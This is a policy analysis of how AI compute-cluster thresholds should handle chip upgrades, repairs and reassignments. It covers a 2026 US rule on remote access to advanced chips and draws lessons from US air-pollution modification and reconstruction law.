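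A fixed classification also lets an operator close to the limit repair its cluster without worrying that the repair will push it over. Suppose a cluster has 101,000 H100s, about 110 chips short of 10^20 FLOP/s. A hundred of them fail, and the supplier now sells only the newer chip, which is worth 2.28 H100s. Replacing the broken chips brings the cluster to about 101,128 H100-equivalents, just over the limit. If the regulator recounted after every change, the operator might leave the broken chips in place or search for used H100s, whereas under a fixed scope it can buy whatever is available.

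### Drift, old sites and shrinking sites

The main objection to fixed scope is that the baseline becomes less accurate with every upgrade. The regulator's file on the gradually upgraded cluster still lists 60,000 H100s and 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, half the actual capacity. Anyone who uses the file to find the largest clusters will overlook this one.

An expiry date limits how long a classification can stay wrong. This cluster crosses the limit in week 35, so a one-year classification leaves it wrongly outside the rule for 17 weeks, and a three-year classification for 121. However, an operator can plan around the date by replacing all its chips in the week after a renewal, then running at the higher capacity under the old classification for almost the whole term. A shorter term reduces this advantage but brings back much of the inspection work and uncertainty that fixed scope was meant to avoid.

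A permit for maximum capacity deals with drift more directly. If the permit allows 1.5 billion TPP, the operator can repair, replace and rearrange its chips below that figure, and needs a new permit before going higher. The baseline may still be out of date, but the regulator knows the most that the site can lawfully contain. The drawback is that this is stronger regulation than a requirement to report large clusters, because companies need permission to grow and the regulator has to be able to detect and punish breaches. Companies will probably also ask for more room than they need, unless larger permits carry duties or fees.

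Exempting old sites also gives their owners a cost advantage. If two companies each run 120,000 H100s, only the one with the newer site has to pay for audits and reports. Companies then have a reason to expand exempt sites instead of building new ones, and a buyer may pay extra for a site because of its exemption. A regulator could end all exemptions on one date, which would remove the advantage at once, or attach them to chips, so that the advantage shrinks as the old hardware is retired. The second option is easier on companies that invested under the earlier rules.

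Fixing the scope at installation can also leave an operator with duties that no longer fit its site. An operator that halves a 120,000-chip cluster has 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s left, yet it keeps the duties of a site above the limit, while a neighbour that has always had 60,000 chips has none. Expiry helps here too, but a company that has just renewed could carry the extra duties for years. It would be fairer to let the operator apply for a new classification once it has sold or dismantled the surplus chips. Switching them off shouldn't be enough, because the operator could switch them on again after it was reclassified.

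## Tracking the current configuration

Under a current-configuration scope, a site's classification changes with its hardware. The operator that halves its 120,000-chip cluster no longer has the duties of a large site, and the one that replaces 1,200 chips a week takes on those duties in week 35. The drafter has to decide how often operators measure capacity, which figure counts when capacity varies between measurements, how soon duties begin after a site crosses the threshold, and when a shrinking site is no longer covered. A threshold for training runs doesn't need that last provision, because a run's total compute never falls.

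### Snapshot, average or highest value

The measurement interval limits how long a crossing can go unnoticed. In the weekly replacement example, an operator that measures every quarter finds the week-35 crossing in week 39, while one that measures once a year finds it only at the end of the year. Fast-growing sites need shorter intervals. Meta's Prometheus site doubled about every two and a half months between October 2025 and May 2026, so it could have doubled between quarterly counts. A rule can also tie the interval to the distance from the limit. An operator might measure a site with 60,000 H100s once a year and before any large delivery, and a site with 95,000 every month.

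Suppose an operator keeps 90,000 H100s at one site and moves another 20,000 in and out as needed. The limit is 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. The rule could count the site's capacity on the last day of each quarter, its average over the quarter, or its peak during the quarter.

| Quarter | H100s in each month | Last-day snapshot | Average | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110,000; 110,000; 90,000 | Below | Above (103,300) | Above |
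| Second | 90,000; 90,000; 110,000 | Above | Below (96,700) | Above |
| Third | 110,000; 90,000; 90,000 | Below | Below (96,700) | Above |
| Fourth | 90,000; 90,000; 90,000 | Below | Below | Below |

A snapshot takes the least work because the operator only has to count its chips on one day. But it puts this site outside the rule in the first quarter, when the site was above the limit for two months, and inside the rule in the second quarter, when the site was above the limit for only one. An operator that knows the date can also move 20,000 chips out the day before. If the regulator picks the day at random, such a move is harder to time, but a random day in the first quarter still has a one-in-three chance of falling in the month when the site was below the limit.

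An average depends less on timing. This site exceeds the limit if the extra chips are present for more than 50 days of a 90-day quarter. But an average can miss a short burst of computing. An operator with 300,000 H100s for ten days and 60,000 for the other eighty averages about 87,000, which is below the limit. At 40 percent utilisation, the 300,000 chips would pass 10^26 operations within those ten days.

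The highest value includes the burst, but it also counts harmless overlaps. An operator that installs 60,000 new H100s before it dismantles 60,000 old ones has 120,000 for a few days, perhaps without using them together. The highest capacity that a site keeps for at least seven consecutive days is probably the best measure for a rule meant to find sites capable of a large training run. An average would be fairer for a fee, which should reflect how much computing capacity the operator had over the whole quarter.

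### Deadlines and leaving the rule

A deadline has to fit the measurement interval. Suppose a site crosses the limit on day 5 of a quarter, the operator measures on day 90, and the rule allows 30 days from the crossing. The deadline then passes on day 35, before the operator measures. The 30 days could instead start on the day of the measurement or the day the operator knows it will cross the limit, whichever is earlier. An operator that schedules a delivery of 20,000 chips, for example, can know that it will cross the limit without waiting for the quarterly count.

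An operator can send a notice within two weeks, but an independent audit may take months. In the third quarter of the example, the site is above the limit only in July, so an auditor who arrived in October would find 90,000 chips. The rule should state whether an audit that has become due still goes ahead after capacity falls.

With one limit and monthly measurements, this site becomes covered by the rule in January, drops out in March, is covered again in June and drops out in August. Separate entry and exit levels prevent this. If coverage starts at 10^20 FLOP/s but ends only below 8 × 10^19, or about 80,900 H100s, this site becomes covered in January and stays covered. The gap between the two levels has to be wider than the site's normal swings. With an exit level of 9.5 × 10^19, or about 96,000 H100s, coverage would still end each time the site dropped to 90,000.

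If the rule started to apply at 250,000 H100-equivalents and stopped applying at 200,000, Colossus 1 would have stayed covered throughout its dip to 209,000 in autumn 2025.

The drawback is that two identical sites can have different duties. A site that reaches 102,000 H100s once and then keeps 90,000 for years stays covered because it never falls to the exit level, while a site that has always had 90,000 is never covered. The rule could solve this by also releasing any site that has stayed below the entry level for four quarters in a row, which is less demanding than the seven quarterly confirmations in the 2024 reporting proposal.

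### The November 2026 rule on remote access

On 19 November 2026, the United States began applying a tracking rule to advanced chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), as an interim final rule, so it binds companies while BIS is still collecting comments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to address a weakness in controls based only on where chips go. Companies based in China couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but could apparently rent time on them elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand moved to neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to supply computing to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues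 Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says the rule aims to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

The rule concerns companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China, Russia and Iran. This report calls these companies "restricted companies". A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP is the sum of the total processing performance of all the covered chips in a group.

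The limit applies to the computing power that restricted companies can use, whatever the size of the site. A data centre with 5,000 H100s has 79 million TPP, but it stays below the limit if its restricted customers have access to only 700 of those chips. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because their chips haven't been exported.

An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several connected sites. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes "linked data centers" as facilities whose physical or digital network lets them operate together. Two sites in different countries can therefore count as one if they are linked in this way.

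The rule covers chips already in place because it applies to a "transfer (in-country)", a change within a foreign country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a change "from a non-prohibited end-use to a prohibited end-use" as such a transfer. An operator that starts giving a restricted company access above the limit therefore needs a licence, even if no chips move and the operator took no part in the original export.

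A supplier that ships covered chips without a licence must notify the recipient that a later change of use may need one. The supplier must also find out how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. An earlier article in the National Law Review advises suppliers to look for changes after delivery as well as at export.

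The rule does not exempt existing arrangements. A data centre that already provided a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies has until 17 February 2027, ninety days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the operator must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it. BIS reviews applications case by case.

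BIS had been more lenient a few months earlier. *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) summarises BIS guidance that, "until further notice", didn't require genuine data-centre operators to stop using their chips if they otherwise complied with export law. An operator that leased 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company on that understanding now provides 15.8 million TPP and probably needs a licence.

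### How upgrades and reassignments cross 12 million TPP

At 15,824 TPP each, 758 H100s total 11.99 million TPP, and a 759th takes the total over 12 million. National Law Review uses 15,832 TPP per chip, which puts 758 chips just over 12 million. The difference comes from rounding the H100's peak speed of 989.5 trillion FLOP/s down to 989 trillion, so an operator this close to the limit needs the exact rating.

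This limit is very low compared with the thresholds for large clusters, at less than 1 percent of 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 758 H100s would take 386 days to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for a training run. But BIS is also concerned with running finished models, which can take far less computing than training them.

A restricted customer's access can cross the limit in several ways.

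| What changes | TPP before | TPP after |
|---|---|---|
| Operator replaces the customer's 700 H100s one for one with chips of TPP 36,000 | 11.1 million | 25.2 million |
| Operator replaces four racks of 72 B200s with four racks of 72 B300s | 10.4 million | 15.6 million |
| Operator reassigns 300 H100s to a customer that already has 500 | 7.9 million | 12.7 million |
| Operator links two sites where the customer has 400 H100s each | 6.3 million at each site | 12.7 million |
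| A company in China buys a customer that has 1,000 H100s | None from restricted companies | 15.8 million |

In the first row, the customer has 700 chips throughout and may not have asked for more computing power. If the operator replaces them one at a time, the 46th replacement crosses the limit. With only the new chips, the customer could have at most 333 and stay below it. Replacing the H100s with H200s would not bring the customer closer to the limit, since both have the same TPP.

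The supplier has to consider the limit before it ships chips for the two upgrades, but the reassignment involves no new shipment. Suppose the 300 H100s used to serve a bank in Singapore whose contract has ended. The operator only changes which customer's jobs the chips accept, and the site's total capacity stays the same. A rule that fixed its scope at export would not cover this change, nor would a rule that tracked the size of the cluster. The change-of-use provision covers it, provided someone at the data centre compares the new allocation with the limit.

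A customer outside the restricted group can also cause the threshold to be crossed through its own work. BIS counts computing supplied to such a customer if the data centre's operator knows that the customer is training models for a restricted company or providing models to one. A start-up in Malaysia leasing 1,000 H100s might take on a Chinese client halfway through its lease, and the operator could not tell from its own records alone.

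BIS also reads a test based on shares into a 2023 export control. Holland & Knight reports that BIS considers an export to be "for" a restricted company if that company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50 percent of the data centre's total compute. Suppose a restricted customer uses 280 of a small site's 600 H100s, or 47 percent. If the operator then sells 100 of the other chips, the customer's share rises to 56 percent although its use hasn't changed. The customer has 4.4 million TPP, far below the 12 million limit, but the next shipment to the site might need a licence.

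### What lawyers find unclear

The biggest open question for operators with several restricted customers is whether to count those customers' computing power together. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't clearly settle this. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as access for "a" restricted company, which suggests a separate count for each. The wording that National Law Review quotes says "companies", which arguably favours a combined count.

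A cautious operator should add up its customers' TPP, at least until BIS clarifies the rule. Under that reading, one customer's arrival can affect the others. In the example, the first two companies together use 9.5 million TPP, and the third takes the site over the limit. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as key issues for companies to raise in their comments, which are due in January 2027.

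Law firms also describe the test for linked sites differently. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer lists sharing resources, balancing workloads "and" replicating data, while Katten uses "or" before replicating data. Two sites that exchange jobs but keep separate data would be linked under Katten's wording, but perhaps not under Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest.

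BIS doesn't define the "significant volume" that brings an existing arrangement under the ninety-day deadline. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect that more than 12 million TPP qualifies, in line with the main limit. If 12 million TPP is also the minimum, the operator with the 1,000-chip lease could avoid the deadline by reducing the lease to 758 H100s in time. That might not help if a smaller amount can be significant.

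The consequences of missing the deadline are uncertain too. The main prohibition applies to exports and transfers, and continuing an old service may be neither. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) adds that it is unclear what happens to a data centre that has applied for a licence but hasn't received one when the ninety days end.

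Commercial recommender systems are the programs that online shops and social networks use to rank products or posts. The rule exempts computing used only for these systems if the supplier reports it to BIS. But as Katten reads BIS's introduction to the rule, operators that serve such systems have ninety days before they too need a licence. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before relying on it.

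Operators also have to work out how to measure a customer's access. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects them to need their own reliable method and advises them to document it. The result can again depend on whether they use the average or the highest value. A cloud customer might use 1,200 H100s for eight hours each night, when they are cheap, and 200 for the rest of the day. It would average 533 chips, or 8.4 million TPP, but peak at 19 million. "Access to" more than 12 million TPP most naturally means the largest amount available at one time, so the highest value is the safer choice. Similarly, a contract that lets a customer use up to 1,000 chips gives it access to 1,000, even if it normally uses half of them.

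A customer's use may keep moving between 700 and 800 H100s, repeatedly crossing the threshold. If every rise above it counts as a new change of use, the operator might need authorisation each time. A licence covering the customer's maximum use would avoid this, much as a separate exit level does for a cluster.

### Accuracy, cost and uncertainty

The argument for tracking is that it keeps the regulator's information correct, while a fixed baseline becomes outdated. An export record can accurately describe a delivery without showing who now uses the chips remotely. A rule meant to limit what certain companies can compute has to track their use of chips in some way.

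Tracking takes more work than a single inspection, but the calculations are a small part of it. A tracking rule can ignore like-for-like repairs, and cloud providers already have to measure each customer's computing use for billing. Finding out who owns each customer and whom that customer serves is the larger task under the November rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to this information, and Katten recommends new terms that forbid resale to restricted companies and allow audits.

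BIS could reduce the cost by exempting small customers from the more detailed checks. This would be fairly safe if each restricted company has its own limit of 12 million TPP. If restricted companies share one limit, 76 of them with ten H100s each would exceed it, and an operator that had checked none of them wouldn't know.

Confidentiality is harder to protect, because frequent capacity figures can show when a developer starts a large training run, and a list of customers is valuable to competitors. Under the November rule, a chip supplier must obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers and be able to give it to BIS. Some suppliers also rent out computing, so they could learn about a rival's business. An operator could certify that restricted customers are below the limit without naming them, or give the names only to the regulator or an independent auditor. A certificate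 without names protects customers better but is harder to check.

The strongest argument against tracking is that an operator's legal position can change without any decision by the operator, such as when a Chinese company buys one of its customers. Even a repair can change it. If a restricted customer has 758 H100s, replacing one with a chip of TPP 36,000 raises the total TPP above 12 million. Lenders face the same risk, and Katten advises them to add export-control terms to data centre loans.

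Operators can protect themselves by setting contractual limits below the legal threshold. A contract that caps a restricted customer at 10 million TPP, or 631 H100s, leaves room for many repairs, but the customer gives up a sixth of the computing it could lawfully use. Katten also recommends a right to suspend service, which would let the operator react quickly to a change of ownership. A drafter could allow thirty days to correct an unexpected crossing of the threshold, as long as the operator reports it and doesn't add capacity in the meantime.

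BIS could remove much of the uncertainty in the November rule, without giving up tracking, by defining "significant volume", settling whether to add customers together and naming a measurement period. Its legal authority is a more basic problem. According to WilmerHale, BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. BIS also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, but Congress hasn't passed it. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. If a court decided that BIS can control shipments but not the later rental of computing, suppliers might still need licences for new chips, but operators could reassign installed chips freely. The rule would then work much like one that fixes its scope at export.

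## Setting triggers for gradual upgrades and full replacements

A reassessment trigger keeps a site's classification in place until a change of a specified kind and size requires a new assessment. It is a middle course between fixing the classification at installation and updating it after every change. An operator that swaps a few broken chips has nothing to report, while one that doubles its capacity must have its site assessed again. New duties follow only if the regulator finds that the site is now above the limit.

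The measured size of a change depends on what it is compared with. A regulator can measure each change separately, add up all changes within a rolling period such as the past twelve months, or compare the site with its baseline, the configuration recorded at the last assessment.

### A site that replaces its chips in four steps

Suppose the limit is 10^20 FLOP/s and the regulator has classified a site with 60,000 H100s as below it. Each quarter, the operator replaces 15,000 of the H100s with chips that each reach 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

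| Quarter | H100s left | New chips | Capacity (FLOP/s) | Rise since last quarter | Rise since baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60,000 | 0 | 5.93 × 10^19 | – | – |
| First | 45,000 | 15,000 | 7.83 × 10^19 | 32% | 32% |
| Second | 30,000 | 30,000 | 9.72 × 10^19 | 24% | 64% |
| Third | 15,000 | 45,000 | 1.16 × 10^20 | 19% | 96% |
| Fourth | 0 | 60,000 | 1.35 × 10^20 | 16% | 128% |

The site passes the limit in the third quarter, although it has 60,000 chips throughout. A trigger set at a 50 percent rise in capacity never fires if the regulator measures each step separately, because the first step is a 32 percent rise and later steps are smaller in percentage terms, since each adds the same amount to a larger total. If the regulator measures from the baseline instead, the trigger fires in the second quarter. If the operator replaces everything at once, capacity rises by 128 percent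 and the trigger fires under both methods.

A per-step trigger also needs a definition of a step. If it means one delivery, the operator can ask its supplier for smaller deliveries.

A rolling period helps, but an operator can avoid the trigger by spreading the upgrade over a longer time. Suppose this operator replaces only 5,000 chips a quarter and takes three years. Capacity never rises by more than 43 percent in any twelve months, so a 50 percent trigger over a rolling year doesn't fire, even though the site passes the limit in the seventh quarter. A 50 percent trigger measured from the baseline fires in the fifth quarter.

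Measuring from the baseline has its own weakness, because a site can cross the limit after a reassessment without firing the trigger again. In the four-step example, the regulator reassesses the site in the second quarter and finds 9.72 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the limit. It confirms the old classification and records the new capacity as the baseline. The trigger would next fire after a further 50 percent rise, at 1.46 × 10^20, but the upgrade ends at 1.35 × 10^20. The site finishes a third above the limit, even though the regulator recently confirmed that it was below.

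The regulator can avoid this by assessing the whole upgrade when the trigger first fires, including chips ordered but not yet installed. Because plans change, the rule should also reopen the classification whenever a site passes the limit itself. An operator far below the limit could ignore this second trigger for years, but one close to it would have to keep a running count, which is much of the work of tracking.

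The rule must also state whether removals offset additions. In the first quarter, the new chips add 3.38 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 57 percent of the baseline, while removing H100s subtracts 1.48 × 10^19. A 50 percent trigger therefore fires in the first quarter if it counts only additions, and in the second if it subtracts removals. Subtracting removals is usually better, because otherwise replacing a failed chip counts as growth.

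### Which change to measure

Added capacity is the natural trigger for a cluster threshold because it is measured in the same unit as the limit. A percentage trigger, however, is too sensitive for small sites and not sensitive enough for sites near the limit. A site with 2,000 H100s would set off a 50 percent trigger by adding 1,000, even though it would still be about 98,000 short of 10^20 FLOP/s. A site with 95,000 would pass the limit by adding less than 7 percent. A fixed amount, such as 10^19 FLOP/s, would exclude the small site's addition but would also exclude the large site's, which is another reason to have a trigger at the limit.

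The share of chips replaced is easy to check from serial numbers. In the example, a trigger set at "at least half" fires in the second quarter, and one set at "more than half" fires in the third. The regulator should measure the share of original chips removed, because an operator that replaces the same 15,000 chips twice has made 30,000 replacements but still has 45,000 originals. This trigger misses expansion, such as when a site keeps all its H100s and adds 60,000 more.

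A regulator can add up spending over a rolling period, and an auditor can check it against invoices. If each new chip costs $40,000, the operator spends $600 million a quarter, which is 32 percent of the cost of 60,000 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each. But a company that leases its chips may have no purchase price to report, and one that designs its own has only an internal cost.

A trigger based on a new chip generation gives the earliest warning. In the example, it fires when the first new rack arrives. It would also fire for a single repair that used a newer chip because the supplier had stopped selling the old model, so it needs a minimum, such as 5 percent of the site's chips. "Generation" is partly a marketing term, since an H200 is no faster at arithmetic than an H100. A drafter could define a new-generation chip as any chip with a higher TPP than those in the baseline.

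A new network link can double the size of a cluster in an afternoon without any new chips, as in the earlier example of two buildings with 60,000 H100s each. Each link is a separate event, so the regulator can assess it individually and count all the chips on both sides. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a technical version of this control, in which manufacturers could build chips that communicate quickly only within a fixed group, or that have an adjustable cap on how many can connect. A rule could then use raising the cap as a clear trigger. The paper also warns that a developer can report its training selectively if nobody knows which devices its cluster includes.

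A change of use matters for rules about what customers do with chips, as when SpaceXAI turned Colossus 1 over to Anthropic. Cloud operators reassign chips constantly, so a change-of-use trigger needs a minimum size and duration. The minimum could be 10,000 H100s moved to training for thirty days. At 40 percent utilisation, they would perform 1.03 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold for a training run.

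| Trigger | Best way to measure it | When it fires in the example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more capacity | From the baseline | Second quarter | Small additions near the limit |
| More than half of the chips replaced | From the baseline | Third quarter | Expansion without replacement |
| Spending above half the cost of the original chips | Over a rolling period | Second quarter | Leased chips |
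| New chip generation, at least 5% of chips | From the baseline | First quarter | More chips of the old type |
| New network link | Per step | Never | Upgrades within one cluster |
| New use | Per step | Never | Growth without a change of use |

The best combination of triggers for a cluster threshold is probably capacity measured from the baseline, any link that joins two clusters, and the limit itself. The other triggers are more useful as early warnings.

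### "Modification" and "reconstruction" in air-pollution law

US air-pollution law sets stricter standards for new plants than for many existing ones, so officials must decide when an altered plant counts as new. The federal standards have used two tests for this since 1975.

The first, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 60.14 Modification* (2018), applies to any physical or operational change that raises a plant's hourly emissions of a regulated pollutant. It compares emissions before and after each change and sets no minimum increase. By that standard, every quarterly step in the 60,000-chip example would count as a modification, because each raises capacity.

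The test exempts routine repair and replacement. It also exempts longer operating hours, which resemble a longer training run because the total rises but the hourly rate doesn't, and higher production achieved without capital spending. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) counts a change as capital spending if it costs more than an annual repair allowance, set as a percentage of the facility's tax value. An operator could keep each change under the allowance and still spend a great deal over several years.

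eCFR's *§ 60.15 Reconstruction* covers plants that are renewed piece by piece. An existing plant becomes subject to the standards, even if its emissions don't rise, when the new components cost more than 50 percent of what a comparable, entirely new plant would cost. It must also be technically and economically feasible for the plant to meet the standards. A data centre that replaced all its H100s with identical ones could meet a similar test without adding capacity.

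The result depends heavily on what "comparable" means. In the example, the operator spends $600 million each quarter, and the test could compare this with three different sums:

- 60,000 H100s cost $1.86 billion, so spending passes half in the second quarter.
- 60,000 of the newer chips cost $2.4 billion, so spending is exactly half after two quarters and passes it in the third.
- The newer chips plus $1.5 billion for buildings, power and cooling cost $3.9 billion, so spending passes half only in the fourth.

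A compute rule that copied the test would need to specify both the type of chip and whether the building counts.

### Adding up the steps

Operators can easily avoid a cost test if each purchase counts separately. A rule for chemical plants, eCFR's *§ 60.488 Reconstruction*, adds together the costs of all continuous replacement programmes that begin within any two-year period. It counts components that the owner will replace as well as those already replaced, and a programme begins when the owner signs a contract to carry it out. If the chip operator signed one contract for all four quarters, the full $2.4 billion would count before the first delivery. The regulator would also assess the finished site instead of the half-upgraded one, which avoids the weakness in the baseline method.

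The same rule excludes pump seals, nuts and bolts, and other frequently replaced parts from the calculation. In a data centre, the equivalent parts would be fans, cables and power supplies, but not the AI chips.

New Source Review, a permit programme that Congress created in 1977, is less mechanical. Owners need a permit before they build a large new source of pollution or make a major modification to an existing one. To stop owners from artificially dividing a project, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats changes as one project if they are "substantially related". EPA (2018) confirmed this interpretation after eight years of reconsidering it. Changes aren't substantially related merely because they happen at the same time or serve the plant's basic purpose. EPA presumes that changes made three or more years apart are unrelated, unless the details show otherwise.

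The National Law Review lists a phased capital improvement project as one sign that changes belong together. The four-quarter upgrade would fit that description. The operator that replaces 1,200 chips a week might argue that each order is ordinary maintenance, but a single budget or board decision covering the whole year would be strong evidence against that argument.

Another air-pollution rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), forbids owners to split a reconstruction into parts to avoid the requirements for new sources. A compute rule could include a similar ban as a backstop but shouldn't rely on it, because a regulator would have to prove why the operator bought its chips in small batches, and limited supply is a legitimate reason to do so.

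The permit programme also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Under eCFR's *§ 52.21 Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the owner of a power plant compares future emissions with the average over any 24 consecutive months it chooses from the past five years. Owners of other plants can look back ten years. This keeps a temporary slump from becoming the baseline, but it also lets owners choose their dirtiest period. After such a slump, Colossus 1 returned from 209,000 to 276,000 H100-equivalents in late 2025, which was a 32 percent rise from the low point but no rise from the earlier level. For a compute rule, the capacity recorded at the last assessment is a better baseline than either of those levels, because the operator can't choose it afterwards.

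### The 20 percent exemption that a court struck down

In 2003, EPA tried to replace its case-by-case judgments about routine repair with a clear number. Under the new rule, an owner could replace equipment without review if the replacement was identical or did the same job, and if it cost no more than 20 percent of the value of the whole production unit. The work also couldn't change the unit's basic design or push it above an existing emission limit, though emissions could rise within those limits.

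The exemption never took effect. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit suspended it in December 2003 and struck it down in *State of New York v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). The Clean Air Act defines a modification as "any physical change" that increases emissions. EPA argued that "change" was ambiguous and that the agency could decide what it covered. The court held that "any" gave the phrase a broad meaning, so EPA couldn't exempt replacements that increased emissions. It accepted, however, that earlier rulings allowed exemptions for trivial increases.

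If a compute law applied to "any change" that raises a cluster's capacity, an agency that exempted increases below 20 percent might lose in court for the same reason. A legislature that wants an agency to exempt small upgrades should therefore give it that power explicitly.

A 20 percent allowance can also be generous if it applies to each replacement separately. If chips cost $40,000 each, an operator could spend 20 percent of $1.86 billion on 9,300 chips at a time and renew its whole site in seven rounds. EPA's condition about basic design might have prevented this, but only if it covered speed. A drafter who borrows the condition should specify that a cluster's basic design includes its peak performance.

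### Replacement engines and time on site

Under the eCFR definition, a portable engine generally counts as "nonroad" and so falls under different standards from a stationary one. It loses that status if it stays at one location for more than twelve consecutive months. If another engine replaces it and does the same or a similar job, the owner has to add the two periods together, so eight months with one generator and five with its replacement would exceed the limit.

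This question has already come up at AI data centres. According to E&E News' *EPA pokes Musk over using unpermitted turbines for AI*, xAI powered its Memphis site with dozens of gas turbines that had no Clean Air Act permits, and argued that it didn't need permits unless the turbines stayed for more than a year. Local health officials agreed. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) then created a category for temporary turbines with a limit of 24 months. Replacing one temporary turbine with another doesn't extend the limit. A turbine that stays longer loses its temporary status for the whole period, including the first 24 months.

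A compute rule needs a similar provision if it ignores short-lived capacity. Suppose it doesn't count chips that stay at a site for less than 90 days. An operator rents 20,000 H100s for 80 days, returns them and receives another 20,000 the same day. No chip stays long enough to count. If the rule adds the first batch's 80 days to the second batch's time, the second batch reaches the limit ten days later.

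EPA lets temporary turbines stand in for permanent ones during maintenance. Operators upgrading a cluster may similarly need extra chips for a few weeks while they test the new ones, and a rule could allow this for a stated period.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

Power plants change slowly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading AI systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows 16-fold over the two-year period in the chemical-plant rule and 64-fold over the three years after which EPA presumes that changes are unrelated. A compute regulator would need a far shorter interval than either before treating upgrades as separate projects. Measuring from the baseline avoids having to choose one.

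Cost also indicates computing capacity less reliably than it indicates the renewal of a boiler, because each generation of chips tends to provide more computing for the money. Suppose the operator keeps its 60,000 H100s and adds 22,500 of the newer chips for $900 million, or 48 percent of the price of the original chips. The spending stays below a 50 percent cost threshold, but capacity rises by 85 percent to 1.10 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is above the limit.

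Under air-pollution law, moving or selling a plant does not in itself count as a modification. A relocated boiler emits about as much as before, but relocated chips can join others to form a cluster that can train a much larger model. The law's permit programme groups plant equipment by industry, common control and adjacent land, whereas chips can also join a cluster through a cable or a software setting.

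The duties differ as well. A plant owner who triggers the rules can install filters or cleaner burners, and the legal standard depends on whether this is feasible. Nothing comparable makes a cluster's computing safe, and many duties under a compute threshold concern the model instead of the building.

### Like-for-like repair

A repair exemption should cover a replacement that has no more TPP or memory than the chip that failed. The operator should have to install the replacement in the failed chip's place and take the failed chip out of service. Repairs then can't raise capacity, so the exemption needs no percentage limit.

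Replacing a chip is harder when nobody sells the old model any more. The same problem arises under US engine rules, and eCFR's *§ 1068.240 Exempting new replacement engines* lets manufacturers build engines to older standards for existing equipment. If an engine that was subject to standards fails prematurely, its replacement can be identical in all material respects. In other cases, the manufacturer must use the cleanest type in its range that fits. Either way, the manufacturer must first establish that no engine meeting current standards would fit.

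For chips, the simplest solution is to let the operator install the newer model without giving notice but count the extra capacity towards the next trigger, because it can add up. At the rate of GPU faults in Meta's Llama 3 run, 60,000 chips would have about 3,700 faults a year. If the operator installed a newer chip after every fault, repairs alone would raise capacity by about 8 percent a year. Not every fault requires a new chip, so the increase would likely be smaller, but an unlimited exemption would still let the site's capacity grow for years.

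Spare chips need a limit too. Without one, an operator could buy 20,000 chips as "spares" and connect them later as repairs. When engine standards change, the eCFR lets manufacturers sell their remaining normal stock but prohibits stockpiling beyond normal industry practice. The reserve servers for the K2 run equalled about 7 percent of those in use. A compute rule could exempt a reserve of that size and count any excess as added capacity.

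### Notice before a full replacement

An operator can replace 60,000 chips in a week, so a regulator relying on quarterly reports may learn of it months late. Under the reconstruction rule in the eCFR, a plant's owner must notify the agency 60 days before work begins, or as soon as practicable. The agency then has 30 days from receiving the notice and any further information it requires to decide whether the work counts as reconstruction. The notice must describe the components, estimate the cost of the work and of a comparable new plant, and state how long the plant will last afterwards.

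A similar notice for chips could list the type and number of chips leaving and arriving, the capacity before and after, the dates of the work, any new network links, and where the old chips will go. Sixty days' notice should be manageable, since a company has to order and pay for 60,000 chips well in advance. The words "as soon as practicable" allow for emergencies, such as a fire that destroys a hall.

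The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2024 reporting proposal would have required quarterly notices covering the next six months. Companies would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. The quarterly notices would usually have given the government earlier warning than a 60-day notice. But a company that decided on a quick replacement just after filing could have finished it before the next notice was due. A separate notice for full replacements would cover that case.

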